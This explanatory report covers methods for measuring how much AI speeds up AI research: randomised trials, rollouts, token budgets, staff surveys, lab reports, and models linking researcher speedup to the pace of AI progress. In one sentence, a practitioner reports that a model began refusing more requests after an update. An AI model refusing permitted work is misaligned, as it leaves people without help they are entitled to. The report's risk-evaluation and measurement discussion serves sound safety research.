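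The pilot is closer to machine learning research than the open-source trials were, and its design can handle parallel agents. Because each participant's active time is fixed, METR can compare what people achieved without working out how much time they spent on each task. The drawback is that the result is not a speedup factor, since the Fable 5 group could produce scripts that run 20% faster without having worked 20% faster. To calculate a speedup factor, METR would need to know how much longer the Opus 4.6 group would have taken to reach the same result. Recording the script's speed throughout the eight hours would help, because METR could then compare how long each group took to reach a given speed.

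Comparing two models also allows some blinding, which is impossible when one group has no AI. Researchers could put both models behind the same interface and hide their names, although experienced users might guess which model they have from the quality of the answers.

To estimate the total effect of AI, an institute could run a new comparison for each release and multiply the results. Three steps of 1.2x would give 1.73x. This assumes that the gains multiply, which fails if people switch to different tasks along the way. Errors also accumulate. If each step were as precise as METR's first trial, the 95% interval for the total would run from about 1.3x to 2.3x. Without a starting estimate of uplift, the total would show only how much uplift has grown since the first comparison. A practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues warned of a "boiling frog" problem, in which the reference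 point shifts gradually and hides a large change in absolute capability.

Each step between models may also be too small to detect. Merali (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, gave 300 professional translators 1,800 tasks with one of 13 models or no AI, and found that training a model with ten times more computing power increased their speed by 12.3%. A 2025 paper with the same title covered consulting, data analysis and management tasks, and found that a model released one year later was associated with about 8% less time per task. At that rate, models released six months apart would differ by about 4%, while the interval for METR's 47 new recruits was 24 percentage points wide. Steps between coding agents may well be larger, since agents have recently improved very quickly, but a comparison that finds no difference could easily have missed a real one.

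The older model must also stay available and unchanged. One practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues said that a model began refusing more requests after an update, and that the team could no longer get the earlier version. An institute would need the lab to guarantee fixed versions of both models throughout the trial.

### Staggered rollouts

Companies often can't give a new tool to all their staff at once. If they choose the order by lottery, researchers can compare teams that have the tool with teams still waiting for it. This estimates the effect of earlier access on people's normal work, and nobody has to give up a tool they already use. A practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues called such rollouts an underused opportunity, since companies often phase in new products anyway and the extra cost is small.

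The early Copilot trials at Microsoft, Accenture and a third company worked much like this. Cui, Demirer and colleagues pooled the three trials because they considered each too noisy on its own. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) cites an analysis in which access to Copilot increased the weekly number of pull requests (proposed code changes) by 12.9% to 21.8% at Microsoft and 7.5% to 8.7% at Accenture. At Microsoft, ten people in the control group started using the tool before their turn. That made little difference in a sample of about 1,500, but it would matter in a lab trial with 50 people.

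A staggered rollout gives a fair comparison only if the order in which teams get the tool is unrelated to how much they would benefit. Companies may prefer to start with their keenest teams, which brings back selection bias. The waiting teams must also work as normal. If they put off suitable work until the tool arrives, their output falls while they wait and the tool looks better than it is. Picking up useful code or habits from the early teams has the opposite effect. The comparison ends once everyone has access, which may be too soon to see the benefit of a tool that takes weeks to learn.

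A randomised rollout also needs logs of who used which model and when. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), a study of a company that set out to double its engineers' output with AI, could not establish this from the company's records. Staff adopted new models some time after release, so the study could treat a release date only as the earliest month in which a model might have had an effect.

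### Usage budgets

An institute could also give everyone the same model and randomise how much they may use it. AI providers meter use in tokens, which are fragments of words, so one group might get a daily allowance of 10 million tokens and another 50 million. Comparing the groups would estimate the value of the extra use. Nobody would have to work without AI, though people on the smaller allowance might still object.

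The estimate is a poor guide to AI's total effect, because people with a limited allowance should use it where it is most valuable first. Suppose a team produces 100 units of work without AI, 140 with a small budget and 150 with a large one. The trial would find a 1.07x gain (150/140), but AI's total effect would be 1.5x (150/100). DORA, Google's research programme on software delivery, also says that high token spending brings diminishing returns and that the teams with the largest budgets often deliver only slightly more. Testing several budgets would show how the returns diminish, but using those results to estimate output without AI would still be guesswork.

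The small allowance must also be small enough to affect what people do, and people must use the large one sensibly. The second condition has already failed outside trials. Fortune (2026) reported that Meta and Amazon had tracked token use through incentives such as employee leaderboards, then scrapped the tracking after staff ran AI on useless tasks to raise their rankings. Hiding each person's usage from their manager would remove some of this temptation in a trial. Staff on the small allowance might also use personal accounts, which would make the two groups' AI use more similar than the researchers think.

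### Whole teams and whole weeks

Assigning whole teams to one arm or the other largely stops colleagues from passing AI's benefits on to the control arm. The trial then estimates AI's effect on a group that works together, including any delay when AI-written code piles up for review. This design assumes that teams have little to do with each other, which is doubtful at a lab where everyone relies on the same training software.

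It also makes the trial much less precise, because people on the same team tend to have similar results. If a fifth of the variation in output is between teams, 80 people in ten teams of eight provide only as much information as about 33 independent people (80 / (1 + 7 × 0.2)).

METR's idea of randomising by developer has a similar drawback. Each developer would be allowed AI for all of their tasks or none, so nobody would have a reason to withhold particular tasks. But METR expects more people to refuse to take part, since developers in the control arm would lose AI for everything, and expects the trial to be worse at detecting an effect.

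Randomising by week gives everyone AI in some weeks and not in others, so researchers can compare each person or team with itself. The comparison estimates the short-run effect of having AI, assuming that one week's work doesn't affect the next. Developers can easily break that assumption by moving tasks between weeks.

Suppose a developer has 20 dull tasks and 20 subtle ones to finish over two weeks, and each takes two hours by hand. AI halves the time for the dull tasks and doesn't speed up the subtle ones, so using it throughout would cut her total from 80 hours to 60, a 1.33x speedup. But if the trial allows AI in only one of the weeks and she saves all the dull tasks for it, they take an hour each, while the subtle tasks take two hours each in the other week, and the trial estimates a 2x speedup. Postponing tasks therefore makes AI look more useful than it is, the opposite of the bias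 from withholding them.

Developers would be less able to postpone work until a week with AI if they learned only on Monday morning whether they could use it that week, or if their tasks for each week were fixed in advance. Alternating between the newest model and the previous one would make postponing less worthwhile and also reduce refusals. Longer blocks, such as a month, make it harder to put work off, but they also require people to go longer without AI, and many developers in METR's trial were unwilling to work without it.

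## What staff surveys and work records show

Surveys and company records avoid the refusals that undermined METR's second trial, because nobody has to give up AI. They also cover people's ordinary jobs, and a lab can collect them cheaply. But nobody is randomly assigned to work without AI, so researchers have to estimate how fast people would work without it from workers' own guesses, their output in earlier months, or colleagues who made different choices about using AI.

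### Speed and value in METR's 2026 survey

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 48 founders and managers. Their median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast. Their median estimates of how much it increased the value of their work were lower, at 1.4x to 2x, depending on how METR phrased the question.

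To measure speed, METR asked respondents how long the tasks they now do with AI would have taken without it. For value, which it defined as whatever "you, your team or your leadership would find valuable", it asked for three estimates. Respondents estimated how many months they would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's, how many copies of themselves without AI their team would have to hire to replace them, and what fraction of the value they would have produced without AI.

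AI can increase speed much more than value, as it did with the dashboard. METR gives the example of an academic who spends four hours of a forty-hour week using AI to build a small website that would take 30 times as long by hand. Even if AI does nothing for the other 36 hours, the week's tasks would have taken 3.9 times as long without it (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30), though the academic's research may hardly have changed. METR had expected many cases like this, and was surprised that the answers about speed and value didn't differ more.

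METR could also check the answers to the three value questions against each other. Someone who would have needed two months without AI to match last month's work should say that they'd have produced half the value without it. METR found a meaningful discrepancy between the two sets of answers. It also expected the number of copies to be higher than the number of months, because splitting a job among several people wastes effort, but the answers didn't clearly show this. The answers correlated moderately, so respondents probably had a consistent general sense of how much AI helps them, without having worked out a number.

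With the same wording, the median respondent put the gain at 1.3x for March 2025 and 2x for March 2026, and forecast 2.5x for March 2027. The March 2025 estimate is a reason for caution about the other two, because it is close to the speedup that developers in METR's first trial believed they were getting in early 2025, when the measured effect was a slowdown.

Several things could have inflated the answers. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and those who did may have had unusual views about AI. Half of the respondents regularly used Claude Code, and people who used AI more reported larger gains. But METR paid about 70% of the participants, an average of $200 each, which may have brought in some less enthusiastic people. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they know more about how badly people judge their own speedup, give that finding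 too much weight, or do work that AI helps less. METR weakly favors the first explanation.

METR also looked closely at the seven respondents who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more value questions. It was confident that two of them, whose public work it could inspect, were overstating their gains. It was suspicious of two more, whose descriptions didn't match its sense of what agents can do. One respondent seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, though METR thought this was a gain in speed or quantity more than in value. The other two gave too little detail to judge.

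Before calculating these figures, METR removed 10 of the 359 responses for problems such as time allocations that added up to an impossible total. The medians for value barely depend on how strict this filter is, but the 3x figure for speed can change with it.

METR tried to check the answers by asking what people would pay to keep AI tools. The median participant said they would sacrifice 29% of their salary to keep them for one month. That seems consistent with a large gain, but METR calls the evidence weak because it used Claude Opus 4.6 to estimate salaries from employer and location, and some participants offered more than their entire wage. Employees are also the wrong people to ask, since most of the extra value goes to their employer. METR suggests that a future survey should put the question to employers and actually take AI away from some respondents for a month. It also advises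 labs to survey managers or productivity researchers rather than the staff whose work is being assessed.

### The staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report

In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic used a staff survey to support its argument that Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR reviewed that part of the report in May, with access to some unpublished material, and concluded that the survey results provided little evidence about the level of risk.

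One reason was the sample size. METR says elsewhere that the staff surveys in the system cards for Opus 4.5 and 4.6 (the documents Anthropic publishes about a model's abilities and risks) had fewer than 20 respondents each. If 18 randomly chosen employees all say that a model can't do something, up to 15% of the staff could still disagree, at 95% confidence. In a sample that small, each answer changes the result by more than five percentage points. METR also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one.

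METR's second criticism was about the survey's wording, and it asked for a different framing and more finely graded answers. For example, if a yes-or-no question asks whether a model could replace a researcher, someone AI barely helps and someone it makes three times as fast could both answer "no". The difference mattered to METR because it thought Anthropic's argument had overlooked the possibility that AI would greatly speed up AI research well before fully automating it.

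The third was calibration. METR's earlier research had shown that accurate answers to such questions are hard to get. Anthropic later polled 130 people on Slack for the system card of its Mythos model, and its autumn polls gave a figure of about 12x. Polling more people gives a more precise estimate of what staff believe, but it can't show whether they are right.

METR still agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied on evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own evaluations and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. METR said it would probably have disagreed based only on the evidence in the original report. Anthropic planned to revise the report, and METR published a second review that anticipated the changes.

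### A company that doubled its pull requests

Work records measure what people did instead of relying on what they believe. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a medium-sized company that makes business software told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, by Hao He and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, uses the company's code history and AI usage logs to find out what happened. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026. The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis.

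Active developers submitted an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in the first four months of 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. But AI models, the company's working methods and the pressure to meet the target all changed over that period, so the ratio is weak evidence of how much AI contributed.

The researchers therefore measured how each developer's output changed after they started using AI, and compared that with the change among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same. Suppose a developer goes from 20 pull requests a month to 30 after adopting an AI tool, while those colleagues go from 20 to 24. The colleagues' 1.2x rise presumably reflects things that affected everyone, so the estimated effect of AI is 1.5/1.2, or 1.25x. This assumes that without AI, the developer's output would have grown at the same rate as the colleagues' output. Output was flat in the months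 before people adopted AI, which supports the assumption, but it would still fail for someone who began working longer hours in the same month they started using AI.

The size of the effect depends heavily on how strictly the researchers removed the company-wide trend:

| What the researchers compared | Pull requests per developer |
| --- | --- |
| April 2026 against early 2025, with no adjustment | 2.09x |
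| Each developer's own change, at April 2026 levels of AI use | 1.72x |
| The same, after removing changes common to everyone in each month | 1.46x |
| Average change after adoption, measured only against people who had not yet adopted AI | 1.14x or 1.18x, depending on the method |

He and colleagues treat 1.46x as their main estimate. Neither of the lowest figures is statistically significant. The researchers think these two methods understate an effect that grows with use, because the methods attribute the company's steep rise in early 2026 to the time period rather than to AI. The 1.46x may also be too high. Output rose by only about 12% when developers first adopted AI, and the rest of the gain is associated with how much AI-written code they had accumulated. Productive people accumulate more code of every kind, so higher output could partly explain the greater AI use, rather than the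 reverse. A study of 16,223 Microsoft engineers by Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill (2026), which He and colleagues cite, has a similar problem. The engineers submitted about 40% more pull requests in the weeks when they used AI most heavily, but they may have used more AI because they were busier.

A public target gives people a reason to submit more pull requests without doing more work. Splitting changes into smaller pieces would be the easiest way, but the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. The researchers interpret these checks as evidence against gaming but accept that none of them measures what the extra code accomplished. AI also tends to write longer code, so larger pull requests don't necessarily contain more useful work. Pull requests that fixed bugs rose 2.6x, compared with 2.1x for new features, and the researchers couldn't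 tell whether the fixes were for old bugs or new ones in AI-written code.

The count also leaves out changes in code review. Pull requests more than tripled, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5x. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share with automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. Reverts (changes that undo an earlier one) did not become more common, which is some evidence against a sudden drop in quality, though hidden defects and hard-to-maintain code can take longer to show up.

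*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analysed public repositories from 224 organisations, most of them prominent AI developers. By the end of the period studied, at least 17% of pull requests showed traces of AI. Humans reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without such traces, and the rate was typically 8 percentage points lower for those with them. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted by contributor, so a few prolific accounts probably caused it. Labs' internal code may get more or less review than these public repositories.

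At the software company, AI raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the smaller increase could be due to chance. The newer repositories also used more modern technology, so age may not explain the difference. The pattern fits the slowdown that METR found in mature projects, and it makes the company's average a poor guide to how much AI helps engineers who maintain a lab's long-lived training software. The company was also close to a best case for AI, since its management was enthusiastic and set no limits on AI spending.

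### From lines of code to releases

Software developers write code in order to ship something. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub through each stage between the two. They combined public records with Microsoft's internal data on who used which AI tools from 2022 to 2026. Developers who adopted every generation of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work unattended, increased their output by very different amounts depending on where the researchers measured it:

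| Measure | Change after adopting all the tools |
| --- | --- |
| Lines of code | 17.3x |
| Files edited | 3.9x |
| Commits (saved bundles of related changes) | 2.8x |
| Pull requests | 2.5x |
| Projects worked on | 1.5x |
| Releases (numbered versions for users) | 1.3x |

To estimate what these developers would have done without AI, Demirer and colleagues matched each one with a similar user from the same calendar week a year earlier. They didn't use developers from the same year because many who appeared not to use AI were probably using it privately. A developer may start using an agent just as she begins a large project, which would make the agent look more useful than it is. The researchers tried to limit this by requiring each matched user to have been about as active on the adoption date and over the previous 12 weeks. They also ran the same analysis on coding tools without AI, and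 checked their autocomplete estimate against the randomised rollouts that Cui and colleagues had studied. Matching still can't account for a developer's plans, and other changes on GitHub during the year could have affected the comparison.

The count of releases could understate the gain, since a release with twice as many features still counts once. The data also cover little internal company software, which is most of what a lab's researchers write. But the results for finished apps suggest that some of the gain in coding really is lost before it becomes useful output. The number of new apps rose on most of the four marketplaces the researchers examined, while total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise on any of them.

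Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the stage before it with human effort. In a simplified form, with every quantity measured relative to its level before AI:

y = [a × x^ρ + (1 − a) × h^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = 1 − 1/σ

Here x is the output of the earlier stage, h is human effort at this one, y is the result, and a is the weight on x. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one input can make up for less of the other. The researchers estimate it at 0.25, which means the inputs are very poor substitutes and gives ρ = −3. If the two inputs have equal weight and human effort stays at 1, raising x to 2.8 raises y to 1.24. That is almost all of the possible gain from x, since raising it without limit gets y only to 1.26. Any further gain has to come from faster reviewing, testing and deciding, or from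 AI taking over some of that work.

The equal weights are only for illustration. The estimate of 0.25 comes from ordinary software, and the researchers warn that their figures may not apply to other fields. Research also has stages after coding, such as interpreting an experiment and deciding whether to trust it, so a lab that counts only code could overestimate its acceleration in the same way.

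### OpenAI's measurements of its own researchers

OpenAI's two research acceleration reports, from September and November 2026, contain the most detailed work records that any frontier lab has published. They focus on how often agents succeed at the tasks researchers give them. For the September report, an AI classifier judged whether the agent had succeeded, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long a human would probably need. "Researcher" meant anyone in the research organisation, including managers and people who build infrastructure.

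According to OpenAI's November report, agents' estimated success rate on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and on four-to-eight-hour tasks from 13% to 35%. Estimated success also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing inference code, which serves models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives estimates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

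Because of those differences, the average success rate can rise even if the agents don't improve. Suppose researchers give agents only monitoring jobs, where they succeed 79% of the time, and inference code, where they succeed 25% of the time. If monitoring grows from 10% of the jobs to 40%, the average rises from 30% to 47%. The Russian site iXBT, in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), reports OpenAI's warning that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate as the models improved. According to the September report, agents did more of every kind of work in August than in January, with notable increases in monitoring and technical help. Agents do well at both (iXBT gives a 72% success rate for answering technical questions), so the average would have risen if these two grew faster than the rest. But OpenAI also found that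 researchers were handing over longer and more complex tasks, which would hold the average down.

The classifier is another source of error. OpenAI left tasks out of the September figures when the classifier wasn't sure of the outcome. If 30 tasks out of 100 succeed, 35 fail and 35 are unclear, the reported rate is 46%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 30% to 65%. OpenAI also changed its method between the two reports, so readers can't safely combine the two sets of figures.

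Success rates are also a poor measure of speed. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours by hand. With an agent, she spends 50 minutes writing the instructions and checking the result, and if the agent has failed, she then does the whole task herself. At a 23% success rate she spends 189 minutes on average, slightly more than without the agent. At 46% she spends 147 minutes, a speedup of 1.22x over working by hand. Doubling the success rate therefore makes her only about 28% faster. She would do better if she could start a second task while the agent worked on the first, or if its failures were partly usable, and worse if she missed its mistakes.

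Naam, who thinks benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do in real work, estimated the length of the longest tasks at which agents succeed 80% of the time. His estimate for OpenAI is about 16 minutes, after a generous adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. For Google DeepMind, which had published a similar chart, it is about nine minutes. These estimates are a useful correction to the headline figures, but an agent that fails more than 20% of the time can still save a researcher time if its work is quick to check.

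OpenAI also reports how much its researchers use agents, and this use has risen much faster than the success rates. The median researcher's daily use cost $2,400 at list prices in October, up from more than $600 in mid-August, though OpenAI presumably pays less than list price to run its own models. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) reports that each researcher's agents ran for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May. These figures measure inputs to research, which can grow much faster than output. At the software company, spending on Claude Code per developer rose about 20x between July 2025 and April 2026, while pull requests per developer rose 1.7x.

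Press accounts sometimes don't make clear what a figure measures. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents* says that "output for the typical research employee" had risen 124-fold since December. The figure appears in a passage about usage, so it probably refers to the amount of text that agents generated. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in these numbers. Its essay *The work now within reach*, about what AI lets business customers do, repeats the company's September figure of 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday.

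The number of experiments per researcher is a more direct measure of research. At OpenAI it reached a record in August 2026, and the company says the rise coincided with greater use of Codex, its coding agent. But OpenAI's computing power had also grown a great deal, which allows more experiments with or without agents. Running more experiments also doesn't help much if they are less well chosen.

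There is also a little evidence on whether models are improving faster. OpenAI tracks its models on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number per model. According to iXBT, progress on this version has averaged 16.4 points a year since August 2025, while Epoch's estimate for the field since late 2024 is 14. OpenAI's rate is 17% higher, a far smaller increase than the growth in agent use. The comparison is rough because the periods and the versions of the index differ. Models released by the autumn may also have benefited little from agents that researchers only began using heavily in the summer.

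### What researchers would trade for their agents

For its November report, OpenAI asked staff what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. iXBT reports 101 respondents.

These answers give a rough estimate of the speedup. A team of ten that would give up four people to keep its agents thinks six people with agents would do about as much as ten without them. If a team's output is proportional to its size, the agents multiply it by 10/6, or about 1.67. If output grows only with the square root of team size, because people duplicate each other's work or wait for the same machines, the agents multiply it by about 1.29. Estimating a speedup from the answer on computing power would require a similar assumption about how much research depends on compute.

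One advantage of this question over asking people how much faster they are is that they compare AI with something whose value they know from experience. It is still hypothetical, since nobody actually lost a colleague or a machine. Staff who have organised their work around agents may be thinking of how disruptive the first weeks without them would be, which would overstate what the agents add to a team that had time to adapt. In another OpenAI poll, which Infobae describes, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the latest internal model to a 2024 model plus the help of a mid-career engineer. The preference was nearly unanimous, but the poll doesn't show how much more they valued the new model.

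Who comes up with the ideas may matter more for the pace of research than any of these trades. Infobae reports that OpenAI asked its researchers who had thought of the core ideas behind two recent models. For GPT-6 Astra, pretraining staff (who work on the first and largest stage of training) credited people with all of them. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released on the day of the November report, some described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, and one credited it with key insights. Researchers working on later training and on safety monitoring still attributed every idea they named to people. Memories of who thought of what are unreliable, and an idea can depend heavily on experiments that an agent ran. But if people still supply most of the ideas, a large increase in coding and monitoring may do little to speed up one of the slower parts of research.

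### The share of research that Claude "leads"

Anthropic publishes a different kind of indicator, the R&D Automation Index. In September 2026 it said that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

A share of work led by AI can't be converted into a speedup without further assumptions. If people used to do the 26% themselves and now spent no time on it, they would finish the old workload in 74% of the time, a speedup of 1.35x. Time spent supervising Claude would lower that figure, and AI's help with the other 74% would raise it. The speedup would also be lower if Claude leads many projects that nobody would have started without it, like the dashboard that wasn't worth eight hours of a researcher's time, because such projects raise Claude's share of the work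 even if the rest of the research goes no faster.

The ratings could overstate or understate Claude's role. A model that rates work from written records will probably find Claude's part in detail, because an agent's steps are logged, but may miss a decision two researchers made over lunch. A strict definition of "leading" would exclude a project that a person directs but that would have taken months longer without Claude.

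## From faster researchers to faster AI progress

AI progress depends on computing power as well as on how fast researchers work, so even an exact measure of how much AI speeds up everyone at a frontier lab would not be enough to tell how fast the lab's AI systems are improving. Estimating that requires a model of how researchers and computing power combine to produce progress. The models in use are simple, and their results depend on a few quantities that nobody has measured well.

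### From labour to algorithms to overall pace

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes one such model. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in its study of Anthropic, which found that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. She wanted to know how much AI must be speeding up Anthropic's researchers to produce that result.

Her measure of progress is effective compute, the computing power used to train a model multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. An improvement that gets the same result from half the computing power counts the same as doubling the number of chips. Better algorithms in turn come from researchers' labour and from experiment compute, the computing power they use to test ideas. Cotra assumes that these two inputs matter about equally, so that the pace of algorithmic progress is proportional to the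 square root of each. If experiment compute grows just as it would have without AI, and AI multiplies labour by s, then:

algorithmic pace = √s

overall pace = (1 − w) + w × √s

Both are multiples of the pace without AI. The weight w is the share of normal growth in effective compute that comes from algorithms, and the rest comes from bigger training runs, which faster researchers don't speed up in this model. The two parts add because multiplying two quantities adds their growth rates. With w at one half:

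| Labour speedup | Algorithmic pace | Overall pace |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.84x | 0.92x | 0.96x |
| 1.22x | 1.10x | 1.05x |
| 2x | 1.41x | 1.21x |
| 4x | 2x | 1.5x |
| 9x | 3x | 2x |

The first two rows use METR's estimates for the original 16 developers and for the ten who came back. If a whole lab sped up by 1.22x, it would gain a little under three weeks of progress a year. The calculation also narrows the statistical interval for the returning developers, from 0.92x to 1.61x for their speedup to 0.98x to about 1.14x for overall progress. The assumptions behind the calculation add uncertainty that this interval leaves out.

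### Working backwards from a doubling

Cotra used the model in reverse, to find the labour speedup needed to double overall progress. If training compute grows at its usual rate, algorithms have to supply all of the extra growth, so they must advance 1 + 1/w times as fast as usual. That is 3x if algorithms normally supply half of growth and 2.5x if they supply two thirds. Cotra widened the range to 2–3x because the size of the acceleration and AI's part in it are both uncertain. Squaring this range gives a labour speedup of 4x to 9x.

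This is the speedup needed when the acceleration begins, and sustaining the acceleration takes a larger one. Researchers find the easy improvements first, so each new one takes more work than the last. Before AI helped much, labs offset this by hiring people and buying chips at a steady rate. A lab that advances twice as fast also uses up the easy ideas twice as fast, while its headcount grows at about the old rate, so the help from AI has to keep growing. Cotra guesses that a lab that has been advancing twice as fast for several months needs a labour speedup of about 10x, though she says the true figure could be much higher or lower.

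The labour speedup needed to keep AI progress at a faster pace could rise quickly. In the rough calibration in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), algorithmic efficiency and research effort each tripled every year before AI began to contribute. At that rate, algorithms that are three times better take three times the effort to improve at the same pace. If algorithmic progress then doubles, the required labour speedup is 4x at the start. After six months, the algorithms are 3 times better than at the start instead of 1.7 times, which puts them 1.7x ahead of the old path. Research effort must then be 2 × 1.7, or about 3.5 times what it would have been, and the labour speedup must be the square of that, about 12x. After a full year, it must be 36x.

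Cotra points out that her 10x is close to the roughly 12x that Anthropic's staff reported in informal polls. The agreement is weak support because METR put little weight on those polls and her range is wide enough to fit many different answers.

The 10x also covers much more than a coding trial measures. Cotra compares it to a bubble in which every researcher lives through ten days for each day outside, so they all think, read, talk and type ten times faster. She adds that a team of ten people would get much less than ten times as much done as one person.

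### Tasks that stay slow

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design, gives the effect of speeding up only part of a job. If AI makes a share p of the work k times as fast, then:

overall speedup = 1 / (1 − p + p/k)

If a researcher spends 60% of her week on coding, monitoring and analysis, and AI makes those tasks ten times as fast but doesn't help with the rest, she does her work as a whole only 2.2 times as fast (1 / (0.4 + 0.06)). Even if AI did those tasks instantly, she would work only 2.5 times as fast. In Cotra's model, that is an overall pace of 1.29x.

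A 9x labour speedup means that AI speeds up tasks that made up at least 89% of researchers' working time, and a 4x speedup means at least 75%. If choosing what to work on and judging the results take up a fifth of that time, and AI doesn't help with either, the labour speedup can't exceed 5x.

Anthropic made a similar correction to its estimate of AI's effect on the whole American economy. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half* reports that the company had estimated a gain in labour productivity growth of 1.0 to 1.2 percentage points a year, but lowered this to 0.6 to 0.8 points after accounting for essential tasks that AI can't speed up.

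Amdahl's law can also underestimate the overall speedup. It assumes that people do the same mix of work as before, one step after another. A researcher who plans her next experiment while an agent writes the code for the current one loses less time to the slow parts. She may also change how she works, for example by running many quick tests instead of thinking hard about a single one.

### Work that is worth doing only because it is cheap

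The labour speedup in Cotra's model has to mean extra research, measured by how many more unaided researchers it would take to make the same progress. The speedup calculated from time saved on tasks can be much larger, as it was for the dashboard.

A researcher might spend 30 hours a week on her main project, where AI makes no difference, and 10 hours directing agents that produce charts and side analyses. The charts and analyses would take 200 hours by hand, so comparing task times gives a speedup of 5.75x (230/40). But she would never have spent 200 hours on them, and thinks they are worth about 15 hours of her ordinary work, so her real gain is 1.125x (45/40). In the model, a 5.75x speedup implies an overall pace of 1.70x, and a 1.125x speedup implies 1.03x.

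METR's spring survey of technical workers shows a smaller version of the same gap. The median speedup of 3x would imply an overall pace of 1.37x, while the median gains in value of 1.4x to 2x would imply 1.09x to 1.21x. Most respondents did not work at frontier labs, so these figures only illustrate how much the result depends on the question asked.

Quick tasks can still be important, though. An extra check that catches a bug before a large training run can save more computing power than a month of clever ideas, but a coding trial would measure only the few minutes saved on the check.

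### How much do people matter, and how much do machines?

Cotra assumes equal weights in her model, which she calls very simple. Past growth rates offer one test of the split between algorithms and training compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that training compute has grown 4 to 5 times a year since 2010, and that algorithmic efficiency improves between 3 and 10 times a year. If training compute grows 4.5x a year, algorithms supply between 42% and 60% of growth in effective compute, so one half is a reasonable guess for w. Doubling the overall pace would take a labour speedup of 11x if algorithms supply 42% of that growth, and 7x if they supply 60%.

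The split between labour and experiment compute matters more and is harder to estimate. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt that gives labour a weight of 0.55 and compute 0.45. The weights can also be estimated from spending. If a lab spends its money as efficiently as possible, each input's share of the budget equals its weight, because otherwise the lab could get more research by moving money from one input to the other. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models, and another that OpenAI used 90% of its 2024 research compute for work other than final training runs. Leaving out the cost of the final runs gives labour a weight of about 0.35.

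| Weight on labour | Overall pace if labour is 2x | Labour speedup needed to double overall pace |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.35 | 1.14x | 7x to 23x |
| 0.5 | 1.21x | 4x to 9x |
| 0.55 | 1.23x | 3.5x to 7x |

The 0.35 figure combines two sources that cover different companies and years, from before labs used coding agents heavily. Labs also don't know the best way to divide their budgets, so their spending reflects beliefs about the value of people and machines that may be wrong. Even so, a lower weight on labour makes large accelerations much harder to reach but hardly changes the effect of a small speedup.

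### The case that compute is the tighter limit

In Cotra's formula, labour can make up for scarce experiment compute without limit. If labour became 100 times as productive, algorithmic progress would go ten times as fast on the same chips. People who expect compute to hold back AI research doubt this, because an idea that works on a small model often fails on a large one. Researchers eventually have to run tests that need a lot of compute, and having more ideas only adds to the number of tests waiting to be run.

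The elasticity of substitution in the previous section's formula can represent this. The square-root rule corresponds to an elasticity of 1. At an elasticity of 0.5, where labour and compute substitute less easily for each other, equal weights give an algorithmic pace of 2 / (1 + 1/s).

| Labour speedup | Overall pace, elasticity 1 | Overall pace, elasticity 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.22x | 1.05x | 1.05x |
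| 2x | 1.21x | 1.17x |
| 10x | 2.08x | 1.41x |
| unlimited | unlimited | 1.5x |

The disagreement over the elasticity hardly matters for speedups of the size that METR's trials found. At 10x, the result depends heavily on which elasticity is right, and with the lower one, no amount of faster labour could double the overall pace. The evidence on the elasticity is poor. Cunningham and colleagues report that Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate it in 2025 from changes in the relative prices of labour and compute, with inconclusive results.

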